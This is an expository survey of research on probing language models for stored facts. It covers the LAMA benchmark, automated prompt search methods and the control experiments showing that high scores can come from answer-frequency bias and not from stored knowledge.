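# Language models as knowledge bases: what probing can and cannot show about stored facts

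## The knowledge-base claim and the first test of it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from a large amount of text. Much of that text states facts, and a model that predicts it well can often complete a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___" with the right city. A knowledge base is a database that stores such facts as explicit entries. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether a language model could stand in for such a database. They built a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) to measure how many facts the models of the day could produce when prompted. A large literature has since followed, some of it using LAMA and much of it criticizing the benchmark.

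### What people want from a knowledge base

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, define a knowledge base as a set of triples. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Dante, born in, Florence). They say a typical knowledge base has thousands of relations, millions of entities (the people, places and things that the facts concern) and billions of triples. The most relevant one here is Wikidata, a free, volunteer-edited knowledge base that feeds data to Wikipedia and supplies about two thirds of LAMA's facts. Wikidata gives each relation a number, such as P19 for place of birth.

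That rigidity buys consistency. AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, give the example of two prompts, "Albert Einstein was born in ___" and "The hometown of Albert Einstein is ___". Taking "hometown" to mean birthplace, a user of a knowledge base maps both onto one triple and gets the same city each time. A language model receives two different strings of words and may well return two different cities. (Consistency is a separate matter from truth. A knowledge base with a wrong entry returns the wrong answer every time.)

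According to the same survey, users also expect to retrieve an entry directly through a query language, change it without affecting others, and see which entries an answer came from. They expect to combine entries as well, so that (Cairo, capital of, Egypt) and an entry placing Egypt in Africa yield the conclusion that Cairo is in Africa. A language model spreads what it learns across millions or billions of numerical parameters, and users cannot look up an entry for Cairo in them.

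*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by testing GPT-3, then one of the largest models, on facts about Alan Turing. Turing never married, and Wikidata records this with an explicit "no value" entry for his spouse. Given "Alan Turing married", GPT-3 ranked "Sara Lavington" as the most likely continuation, with a probability of 21%. It also gave Warrington as the town where Turing died, but he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspect that this error comes from reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace, but they could not confirm this, and a curator who wanted to fix the mistake would not know what to change.

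Knowledge bases have gaps too. Wikidata listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a French citizen but left out his American citizenship. No major knowledge base had a relation for who worked with whom, while GPT-3 could correctly name several of Turing's colleagues. Knowledge bases also take a lot of labour to build. To fill one from text, a program has to find the names in a sentence, work out what the pronouns refer to, match each name to the right entry and classify the relation between the entries. Most of these steps need hand-labelled examples, and a mistake at one step carries over into the next. Petroni and colleagues found language models attractive because they need no list of permitted relations and no labelled examples, and users can put any question to them.

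### How a model fills a blank

Two kinds of model were in use in 2019. A next-word model reads from left to right. At each position the network condenses the words so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into one score s(w) for every word w in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), with the sum running over every word v in the vocabulary.

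The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. Softmax never gives a word a probability of zero, so there is always a top-ranked word, whether or not the training text contained the fact, whereas a knowledge base returns nothing when an entry is missing.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it to predict a random 15% of the tokens in each passage from the text on both sides (a token is a word or a piece of one). They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. The final step is the same softmax, over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The training text was about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The larger version, BERT-large, has 340 million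 parameters.

The test is a cloze test, the fill-in-the-blank exercise that Taylor described in 1953, and this format makes a masked model easy to quiz. For each relation, a researcher writes a template, such as "X was born in Y" for place of birth, then turns a triple into a question by putting its subject in the X slot and leaving the Y slot blank. In BigScience's *lama*, a public copy of the Wikidata part of the benchmark, one row has the subject "Ericsson", the relation P740 and the template "X was founded in Y". These give "Ericsson was founded in ___", and the expected answer is Stockholm.

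The position of the blank in LAMA's templates affects BERT and next-word models differently, and this probably accounts for some of BERT's lead. In "Paul Toungui is a ___ by profession", BERT can use the words "by profession" to fill the blank. A next-word model has to predict the word from "Paul Toungui is a", which almost any noun or adjective could follow.

### Inside LAMA

LAMA draws on four sources. The largest is T-REx, a dataset that pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text expressing them. Petroni and colleagues took 34,039 facts from it, covering 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, and wrote one template per relation by hand. Google-RE supplied 5,527 facts about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge, supplied 11,458 items such as "Ravens can ___" (fly). The last 305 items are questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension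 test, rewritten as statements. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

The main score is precision at one, or P@1. For each fact, the model ranks every candidate word by probability and scores 1 if the top word is the expected answer and 0 otherwise. Given "Adolphe Adam died in ___", BERT-large put Paris first with a probability of about 61%, which scores 1. Given "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", it gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, with Rome listed first. The answer is Florence, so it scores 0. Petroni and colleagues averaged the scores within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with a few hundred facts counts as much as one with a thousand. When a question had several right answers in the data, they removed the other right answers from the ranking before scoring each one.

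Two restrictions affect all the results that follow. The test counts only single-token answers, because generating a longer answer involves extra settings (how many candidate phrases to keep, how to compare a long one with a short one) that would have made the results harder to interpret. Every model also chose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, the overlap of all their vocabularies. The right word is harder to rank first in a longer list, so using each model's full vocabulary would have been unfair. ELMo, one of the other models, had some 800,000 words, while BERT had only 30,000.

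The single-token rule means that "United Kingdom" and "Sesame Street" can never be answers, as Heinzerling and Inui point out. The remaining questions are also easier than average. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, note that words shared by many vocabularies are frequent words, so the answers to LAMA's geographical questions are mostly countries and well-known cities, hardly ever villages. They built a broader test with 234 relations and answers of any length. Later next-word models scored 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on the new test, on a measure that combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that are given. KAMEL is also harder because it includes numbers, questions with up to ten answers and many obscure subjects, so the single-token rule explains only part of that drop.

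Strict marking, by contrast, lowered scores. BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs", but the expected answer was "dog". For the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it ranked "Labour" above "Labor". Kenya has diplomatic relations with both India and Uganda, but the model ranked India first and the answer key listed Uganda. The key is also inconsistent. Most of the founding places in the BigScience copy are cities, but the one for the band Cocteau Twins is Scotland, so a model that named a Scottish town would get no credit.

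### The scores

A raw percentage on such a test means little without a comparison, and the choice of comparisons is one of the LAMA paper's strengths. One baseline always guesses the most common answers for a relation, whatever the subject. It takes its frequencies from the test data, so its score is the highest that this kind of guessing could achieve. Another is a conventional extraction system that Sorokin and Gurevych published in 2017. Petroni and colleagues gave it the sentences known to express the test facts, let it build a small knowledge base from them, and queried the result.

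One version of the extraction system had help from an oracle. If the system extracted any triple with the right relation from the sentence, the oracle attached it to the correct subject and object, even if the system had got either of them wrong. The system scored 6.1% on the Wikidata facts without the oracle and 33.8% with it. BERT-large, with no further training and no access to any text, scored 32.3%, and the guesser scored 22.0%.

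| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Commonest answers | Extraction with oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.3% |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 32.3% |

The near-tie with the extraction system made the paper famous, and it is a real achievement for a model that nobody had trained to store facts. But the comparison was with a single off-the-shelf extractor from 2017, whose score barely moved when Petroni and colleagues gave it more text. A good knowledge base that people had checked would have been much harder to match.

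The results for each type of relation deserve more attention than the total. In a one-to-one relation, such as "capital of", each subject has its own answer, so a guesser who ignores the subject gets almost nothing right. BERT-large got 74.5%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the model had learned something specific to each subject, but it comes from only two of the 41 relations. The total is an average over relations, and without these two BERT-large falls to about 30.1% while the guesser rises to about 23.1%, which cuts the gap from ten points to seven. On many-to-many relations, such as which countries have diplomatic ties with which, the gap is a little over two points.

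The gap between BERT-large (32.3%) and the guesser (22.0%) also does not measure the share of answers that the model knew, because the two may have been right about different facts. The baseline does show that a system with no information about the subject can score 22.0% on these relations. Four of the six models in the study scored lower than that, and the best of those four, the next-word model Transformer-XL, reached 18.3%.

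BERT-large was again the best language model overall on the other sources, though its scores were lower. It scored 10.5% on Google-RE, against 7.6% for the oracle-assisted extractor, but on dates of birth it scored 1.4%, below the guesser's 1.9%. It scored 19.2% on ConceptNet and 17.4% on the SQuAD questions, where DrQA, a system that looks answers up in Wikipedia, scored 37.5%.

Petroni and colleagues also reported how often the right answer was among a model's first ten choices. For BERT-large, this was about 60% of the time on the Wikidata facts. On the SQuAD questions it was 57.1%, close to DrQA's 63.5%. They argue that another program could use a correct answer even if it ranked fifth. That may be true, but BERT-large nearly always offered answers of the right type, such as languages for a question about languages, and when there are few plausible languages, the right one can easily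 make the top ten.

### Knowing, and the lower bound

Petroni and colleagues needed a definition to turn these scores into a claim about knowledge. They say a model knows a fact "if it can successfully predict masked objects in cloze sentences" that express it. The definition covers only this behaviour and sets no condition on how the model acquired the fact, where it stores it, or how it answers related questions. Other researchers have since proposed stricter definitions. The definition also refers to "sentences" in the plural, while the benchmark tests only one wording for each relation.

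They acknowledged that the choice of template affects the score, and for some relations they had found both better and worse wordings than the ones they used. Since a model may miss a fact only because the question was badly worded, they concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Later work kept returning to this argument. They defended using a single wording by analogy with ordinary databases. A knowledge base has one identifier for each relation. If the identifier is "works-for" and a user types "is-working-for", the user gets nothing back, and accuracy is zero even though the facts are all there. On this view, the test is fair to language models because databases are held to the same standard.

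The argument is right that a clumsy template can make the score understate what the model knows. But the score may just as easily overstate it if some correct answers come from something other than a stored fact, so the argument doesn't establish a lower bound. The paper's own guesser gets 22.0% right with no knowledge of any subject. The database analogy also fails here, because a query with a wrong identifier returns an empty result, whereas a clumsy prompt still returns a word, which may be right by luck. Later researchers searched for better prompts to raise the bound, but control experiments showed that a prompt tuned on example facts can gain part of its score from regularities in those examples.

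Petroni and colleagues were more careful about hits when they discussed their results. The sentences behind the Google-RE facts were probably in BERT's training text, and they warn that BERT-large's lead "does not mean it does so for the right reasons". It might have learned from co-occurrence, or how often two names appear together, without learning what the text said about them. A model that has only linked "Dante" with "Florence" will complete "Dante was born in ___" correctly, but it will also complete "Dante died in ___" with Florence, although he died in Ravenna. A test that includes only the first prompt cannot distinguish that model from one that has learned both facts.

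They found a further sign in the training text, which they had to reconstruct because the original was not available. BERT-large's accuracy on the Wikidata facts rose with the number of times the answer appeared in that text, but not with the number of times the subject appeared. If accuracy depended mainly on how much the model had read about the subject, one would expect something closer to the reverse. A preference for common words as answers would produce this pattern, though a correlation cannot show that it was the cause. Accuracy also rose with the probability that the model gave its first choice, so BERT-large was often right when it was confident.

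They ran one test of how much the wording mattered. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences expressing each fact, masked the answer in each sentence, and measured how much its rank varied. The rank varied least for the two BERT models and the version of ELMo trained on Wikipedia. Those three were probably also trained on more of these sentences than the other models, so the result may reflect memory of particular sentences as much as any consistency about the facts.

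### What outlived the models

All six models were superseded long ago, and the masked design has mostly been superseded too. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that next-word prediction had by then become the most popular way to train a language model. The 2019 scores don't show what current models can do. The test method has lasted much better. Researchers take facts from a knowledge base, turn each into a piece of text with the answer missing, and count how many the model completes correctly.

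The benchmark needed only small changes to work with models that predict the next word and cannot fill a blank in mid-sentence. The BigScience copy adds a plain question to each row ("Where was X founded?"). Kalo and Fichtel put a few solved examples before each question so that the model would answer in a form they could score. Other researchers cut the sentence off before the answer. Bau Lab's *known 1000* is a file of such prompts with a next-word model's continuations. For the Irish poet Eavan Boland, the prompt is "Eavan Boland was born in", and the model continued with "Dublin, Ireland, in 1971" and then referred to the poet as "he". The entry lists only "Dublin" as the answer, which is correct, but the year and the pronoun are wrong, since Boland was a woman born in 1944.

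In *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) counted 44 datasets that had been proposed or used to test models' factual knowledge, and identified LAMA as the most prominent for general knowledge. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) still described turning knowledge-base facts into questions as one of the two usual ways to evaluate a model as a knowledge base. They object that counting correct answers treats a model that admits ignorance the same as one that invents an answer, a difference that matters greatly to anyone using the model as a knowledge base. When they tested 26 models, the larger ones did worse on questions whose answers no model could have learned, and were more consistent in their wrong answers.

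Even LAMA's critics tended to work with its materials. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gathers their objections, including that models do well when a name makes the answer easy to guess and that answers change when someone rephrases or negates the prompt. To make the point about names, Poerner and colleagues deleted the facts that were too easy to guess from LAMA. Other researchers kept the facts and replaced the hand-written templates.

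## Prompt search and its control experiments

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation and acknowledged that other wordings might work better. A model that learned "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" might fail on "Barack Obama was born in ___" because its training text had worded the fact differently. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups used automated searches to find better prompts, and the score on LAMA's Wikidata facts rose from 31.1% to 48.6%. Both scores are for BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter version of BERT that scores about one percentage point below BERT-large with the hand-written templates.

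The search programs needed example facts to learn from. Much of the argument since then has been about what they learned.

### Three ways to search

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, used only ordinary English prompts, which their method, LPAQA, collects in two ways. The mining method starts from known subject and answer pairs, finds Wikipedia sentences that contain both names, and keeps the words in between, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "x was born in y". This misses the useful words in "The capital of France is Paris", because they come before the subject. For such sentences, a parser traces the grammatical path between the two names, and the phrase that covers the path becomes the prompt "capital of x is y". The paraphrasing method translates a prompt into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones, then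 ranks the 49 results by round-trip probability. For example, it might turn "x shares a border with y" into "x adjoins y".

To choose among the candidates, Jiang and colleagues gathered about 950 further facts per relation from Wikidata, none of them in the test, and measured how many each prompt got right. They then used either the best prompt alone or a weighted combination of prompts:

s(y) = Σ w_i log p(y | x, t_i)

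Here p(y | x, t_i) is the probability that the model gives answer y when subject x is inserted into prompt t_i. The weights w_i add up to one, and the program uses the example facts to tune them for each relation.

The best single prompts raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1%, and the best combination raised it to 39.6%. BERT-large rose from 32.3% to 39.4% with the best single prompts and to 43.9% with the best combination. A one-word change, from "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position", added 23 points on that relation.

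Jiang and colleagues also noticed that common answers can inflate the score. More than half the answers for native language are French, so a prompt that favours French scores well without retrieving facts about individual people. They therefore computed a second score, which averages the accuracy for each distinct answer, so that French counts once. On this score the majority guesser falls from 22.0% to 2.2%. For BERT-base, the best single prompts only matched the hand-written ones, at 22.8%, while the best combination reached 26.6%. BERT-large rose from 25.7% to 28.1% with single prompts.

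Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up on English. An AutoPrompt prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. Every trigger starts out as BERT's mask symbol, and the program then replaces triggers one at a time. It runs a batch of example facts through the model and computes the gradient of the log probability of the right answers with respect to the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to those numbers would help most. For every token w in the vocabulary, with embedding e(w), the program computes

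e(w) · ∇ log p(right answer | prompt)

which estimates how much swapping in w would help. The estimate is rough, so the program tries out the most promising tokens by running the model on each, and keeps the best.

The resulting prompts scored 43.3%, and they are gibberish. To get a musician's genre from BERT, the program put "fireplacemade antique son alto" after the name. For an athlete's position, it used "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the example facts from the prompts, to stop the program from "cheating" by including common answers.

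Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went one step further and gave up on tokens. The model turns every token into an embedding anyway, so their method, OptiPrompt, puts embeddings straight into the prompt, and these need not match any word. For each relation it adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(o | t(s)), with the sum running over the pairs (s, o) in D.

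D is the set of example facts for the relation (800 for training), s is a subject, o is its answer, and t(s) is the prompt with s filled in. The loss L falls as the model gives higher probability to the right answers. BERT's parameters stay fixed. The method worked best when it started from the embeddings of the words in the hand-written template, scoring 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt on the same vocabulary.

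On the two relations about capitals, however, hand-written prompts scored 68.0%, higher than AutoPrompt (58.0%) and OptiPrompt (59.6%). Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that a search easily misses them. But these are also the relations where each subject has its own answer and guessing almost never succeeds, so a program has little to learn from the examples.

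### Facts from a network with random weights

All three groups kept their example facts apart from the test facts. That seems enough, because learning where Dante was born tells nobody where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues checked the assumption by building two classifiers that see the example facts and have no access to BERT. One always gives the most common answer for the relation, and it scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the words in the subject's name:

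score(o) = P(o) · Π P(o | w_i)

P(o) is the share of example facts with answer o, and P(o | w_i) is that share among facts whose subject contains the word w_i. The classifier based on these frequencies scored 24.6%. On the relation "member of", its score rose from 2.2% to 59.6%, largely because it associated "football" in a subject's name with the answer FIFA. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers, where a product's name can include its maker's, as in BMW M Coupe.

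Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can use such patterns. They replaced all of BERT-base's learned weights with random numbers and ran the prompt search on this random network. Researchers who read information from a model's internal states had already devised controls of this kind. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt still scored 19.9% with the random network, compared with 50.8% with the real BERT-base. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers came from prompts that made it give the most common answer every time.

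The random network holds no facts but still gets a fifth of the questions right with optimised prompts, so accuracy with such prompts can't be treated as a lower bound on the facts a model stores. Shin and colleagues had preferred prompts to trained classifiers partly because prompts add few new parameters that could store what the method itself learns. But even five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry about 74 bits of information, and picking one answer from LAMA's list of 21,000 takes only about 14.

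Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't isolate stored knowledge either. The trained BERT may store some of the facts that the random network gets right by luck. The prompt search can also exploit far more in the trained network, so the random control may understate what a prompt can learn. AutoPrompt shows this most clearly. It scored 0% on the random network, but on the trained BERT-base its prompts for six relations draw the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, for position held, is "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and it gives "bishop" for every subject in the test.

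On musical genre, prompt search produces a large gain that is not evidence of hidden facts about musicians. The hand-written template "X plays ___ music" scores 0.8% and AutoPrompt scores 55.3%, but AutoPrompt's prompt almost always gives "jazz", and OptiPrompt gets the same 55.3% from a model with random weights.

Even prompt searches confined to English change how often a model gives a particular answer. When LPAQA changed "X has the position of ___" to "X has the position of a ___", the share of BERT-base's answers that were "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" is the correct answer for 27.3% of LAMA's examples of this relation.

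### Gains on the hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if any of three systems trained only on the example facts got it right, and hard otherwise. The three systems were the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with random weights throughout, and a BERT with random embeddings. All scores in the table are for BERT-base.

| Prompts | Hard (23,493) | Easy (10,546) | All facts (34,039) |
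|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA, one prompt | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt leads the hand-written prompts by 27 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt still leads by 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is the best evidence that prompt search finds information in the model. The split even puts OptiPrompt at a disadvantage, since facts with the most common answer are mostly in the easy set and a prompt that favors that answer loses points on the hard set.

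Almost two fifths of the gain, though, comes from three of the 41 relations (citizenship, religion and continent), and the original templates for citizenship and continent are clearly flawed. LAMA's citizenship template reads "Jens Evensen is ___ citizen", with "Norway" as the answer. BERT-base fills in a word like "Danish", which fits the grammar, and it scored 0.0% on the relation. LPAQA's rewording, "X is a citizen of ___", raised the score to 41.5% on all facts, most of the way to OptiPrompt's 47.1%. For continents the template is "Snowdon is located in ___", and BERT-base's prediction, "Wales", is true but counted as wrong. On birthplace, where the original template was already clear, OptiPrompt scored 14.0% on the hard facts and the hand-written prompt 14.4%.

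So a better prompt can find more facts when the old one was badly worded, and a person could often have fixed the wording by hand. Zhong and colleagues caution that a fact they call "hard", because their three systems failed on it, might still be predictable from the examples by some other system. A trained BERT has learned a good deal about names that a randomly initialized one has not, and OptiPrompt may have learned to use it. For example, when asked where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked, OptiPrompt correctly answers Oslo and AutoPrompt answers Copenhagen, but either answer could be guessed from a Scandinavian-looking name.

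### Different questions, the same answers

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) kept the prompts but changed the test facts. They built WIKI-UNI, a set of about 70,000 Wikidata facts for the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. For each relation, they sampled facts, counted how often each answer occurred, and took the median count. They then cut the more frequent answers down to the median and dropped the less frequent ones.

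BERT-large with the hand-written templates scored 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Some drop was expected because the answers in WIKI-UNI are relatively more obscure. The distribution of the model's answers is more telling than its accuracy. In LAMA, the five most common correct answers to a relation cover 48% of the facts on average, compared with only 8% in WIKI-UNI. The model's own five most common answers made up 58% of its replies on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, so the spread of its answers barely changed even though the questions had changed a great deal.

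To find out where that spread came from, Cao and colleagues blanked out the subject as well as the object. "___ was born in ___" contains no name, so BERT-large's predictions for the second blank must come from the template. They call the resulting probabilities the prompt-only distribution. In more than half of the relations, its correlation with the model's actual answers on WIKI-UNI was above 0.6. They conclude that the model mostly guesses from the template, with "moderate impact" from the subject.

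They also compared the prompt-only distribution with LAMA's answer key, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q this is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The hand-written templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36%. LPAQA's mined prompts had 10.40 and 39.49%, and AutoPrompt's had 10.27 and 40.36%. In other words, the prompts that scored better were those whose answers looked more like the answer key before they contained any subject at all.

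LAMA has a relation for the city where someone worked. The hand-written template "x used to work in y" scored 11.01% with BERT-large, and its divergence from the answer key was 19.07. The mined prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, with a divergence of 2.21, though it is plainly a worse way to ask where people worked. A few of its correct answers may be legitimate, since some people do work where they were born, but that can hardly explain a score nearly four times as high.

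The wrong question might help in two ways, and the divergence does not separate them. "Was born in" almost forces the answer to be a city, whereas a person can "work in" advertising. This is the same kind of repair that "X is a citizen of ___" made. "Was born in" may also favour the particular cities that are common in LAMA's key, and if that were the only effect, the gain would be worthless.

*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) came close to separating the two. It restricted BERT-base to answers of the right type, so that no prompt could gain by making the type clearer, and tested four kinds of prompt on both test sets. It also scored a baseline that always gives the answer each prompt favours most.

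| Prompts (BERT-base, right type given) | LAMA | Favourite answer only, LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1% | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| LPAQA | 38.1% | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4% | 16.5% | 23.1% |

OptiPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 12 points on LAMA but by only 3 on WIKI-UNI, and AutoPrompt's lead falls from 7 points to less than one. On LAMA, each method's lead is also close to its lead in the "favourite answer" column, as one would expect if the search had mainly tuned the prompts to favour common answers.

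Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They computed the final vector that BERT uses to score candidate words, once for the full question and once for the template with its subject blanked, and subtracted the second from the first. With the template "X is developed by ___", BERT-base had named Intel as the developer of iChat, and after the subtraction it named Apple. The subtraction lowered scores on LAMA by up to 16.7 points for the most biased prompts and improved retrieval elsewhere by up to 10. Afterwards, the hand-written prompts did at least as well as the searched ones, except for OptiPrompt, which kept some advantage. This matches what Zhong and colleagues found on the hard facts with a quite different method. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) describes an attempt to address the bias earlier, by tuning the prompt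 so that the plausible answers are equally probable when the subject is blank.

Cao and colleagues go too far when they say that the earlier scores measured how well a prompt fits the dataset "rather than" the ability to extract facts. A guesser who ignored the subject and gave the most common answers would score about 1.68% on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large scored 16.47%, roughly ten times as much, so its answers clearly depend on the subject. Their evidence does support the weaker claim that we can learn little about how many facts a model has stored from its LAMA score alone, and especially from a rise in that score.

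### Worked examples, added context and a simpler model

Besides rewording the question, researchers can raise a score by putting a few solved examples in front of it. Cao and colleagues gave BERT-large ten examples per question, none containing the right answer, and its precision on LAMA rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. On citizenship questions, precision rose by 43 percentage points, and every corrected answer had previously been of the wrong type.

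They then ranked the right answer only among candidates of its own type, such as Florence among cities. The examples raised that rank for 33% of the questions, lowered it for 31% and left it unchanged for 35%, which is about what would happen by chance. The examples therefore helped the model produce the right type of answer, such as a city, but did not help it find the right answer within that type.

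Adding a relevant passage to the prompt can also raise precision. With the opening paragraph of a document retrieved by a search system, BERT-large reached 41.44%. The gain came from the 45% of questions where the paragraph contained the answer, on which precision rose from 34.83% to 64.13%. On the others it fell slightly, from 25.37% to 23.26%. When Cao and colleagues masked the answer wherever it appeared in the paragraph, precision was still 35.66%. Most of the remaining gain came from paragraphs in which BERT-large could fill in the masked answer from the rest of the text. A passage can therefore reveal an answer even when the answer is masked, so a high score with context is better evidence that the model can use the passage than that it has stored the fact.

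*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) tested how hard it is to pick the right answer once its type is known. Given a list of possible answers for each relation, BERT-base scored 39.6%. The same lists were given to fastText, a much simpler system that learns one fixed vector for each word or word piece and cannot read a sentence. It saw only the subject, not the relation, and scored 41.2% by picking the candidate whose vector was closest to the subject's.

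fastText learns only which names occur near each other in Wikipedia, which is the bare association that Petroni and colleagues had warned about. When Dufter and colleagues removed the facts with the most common answer, fastText's score rose to 42.5% and BERT's fell to 35.7%. But the comparison does not test BERT's ability to infer from the template what kind of answer to give, which it does well. fastText also needed a vocabulary of half a million entries to score 39.9%, slightly above BERT, and a million to reach 41.2%. With BERT's own vocabulary it scored 26.9%. The result shows that association is enough to match BERT on this test, but not that BERT itself works by association, since the two systems could be right about different facts.

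### Doing without the template

One response to these problems is to stop writing templates. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* that any wording can give the model extra information. For example, the LPAQA prompt "x is elected y" outperformed "x has the position of y" for positions held. The word "elected" rules out some answers in advance, such as "professor", since professors aren't ordinarily elected. Their method instead lists names and birth years without any connecting words, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model has to continue with 1879.

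The method uses 50 pairs for each relation. Across 12 relations and four open models, it got 61% of facts right when the models wrote their answers freely, against 45% for human-written prompts and 32% for mined ones. When the models chose from 100 options of the right type, the figures were 78%, 71% and 50%. The lead over human-written prompts thus shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the options are all of the right type, much as the work on BERT would suggest.

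Wu and colleagues' method gives a model 50 example pairs of names and answers, with no template. This removes the search for a lucky wording and the need to fit a prompt to each model, which let them compare 49 models on equal terms. But a model can still learn from the pairs which answers are common and which kinds of name go with which answer. Wu and colleagues did not run the method on a network with random weights, though that control would reveal little, because an untrained network could not learn from examples in its input either. A test set with evenly spread answers would be more informative. For one relation, they kept all the examples and put human-written and mined wordings back between the names and the answers, which made little difference. That suggests the results depend mainly on the many examples and less on the missing template.

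The examples also have to be correct. Given a list of Nobel laureates with invented birth years, Llama 2 7B answered 2007 for the physicist Peter Grünberg, who was born in 1939. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, including invented people in the list hurt performance far less.

Another way to avoid templates is to blank out the answer in real sentences. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 masked models both ways. BERT-large got 72% right on the Wikipedia sentences behind LAMA's facts and 30% with the templates for the same facts. The models' ranking also changed, with RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, placing seventh on the sentences and twelfth on the templates. Models also tended to repeat the same answer across different subjects more often with templates than on natural text.

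The 72% can't be taken as the true figure, or the 30% as an underestimate, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and may have seen some of those sentences, and a real sentence usually carries more clues than a template. To rule out the first problem, Shaier and colleagues built a new set from medical abstracts published after all their models had finished training. Those sentences still contain clues. One describes the amyloid precursor protein as "encoded by the ___ gene on chromosome 21", and the missing gene symbol, APP, is the protein's initials.

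### Cues in newer models

Most of these controls used BERT and its relatives, and the size of the effects may not carry over to later models, but the general problem does. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked newer models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. For smaller models, a simple statistical model that used only surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own stated numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numbers when those numbers were reliable, while models with 7 to 8 billion did not. All the models relied more on their numbers when they reasoned in writing first.

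*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that recent models still fail to recall facts they have encoded when a question differs from the way they learned them, so another wording can bring a fact out. This supports a version of the original hope behind prompt search, but it is hard to tell whether a prompt has helped the model recall a fact or given away the answer.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, addressed this difficulty by leaking part of the answer on purpose. They wrote the first token of the correct answer into the model's reply and let the model continue. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. In controls similar to those above, a random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered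 accuracy, and an opening phrase with no information about the answer had no effect.

Those controls show that the content of the token matters, as one would expect if the token were a clue. Sok and colleagues therefore added another control for cases where the right start of the answer was not among the model's top choices. They compared the right start with a wrong start for the same type of answer, to which the model had initially given the same probability. The models continued the right start with more confidence, which a clue about type or frequency cannot explain. But searching over possible first characters without using the correct answer helped little, because the models still gave their own wrong start a higher probability.

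## Guesses from names and social stereotypes

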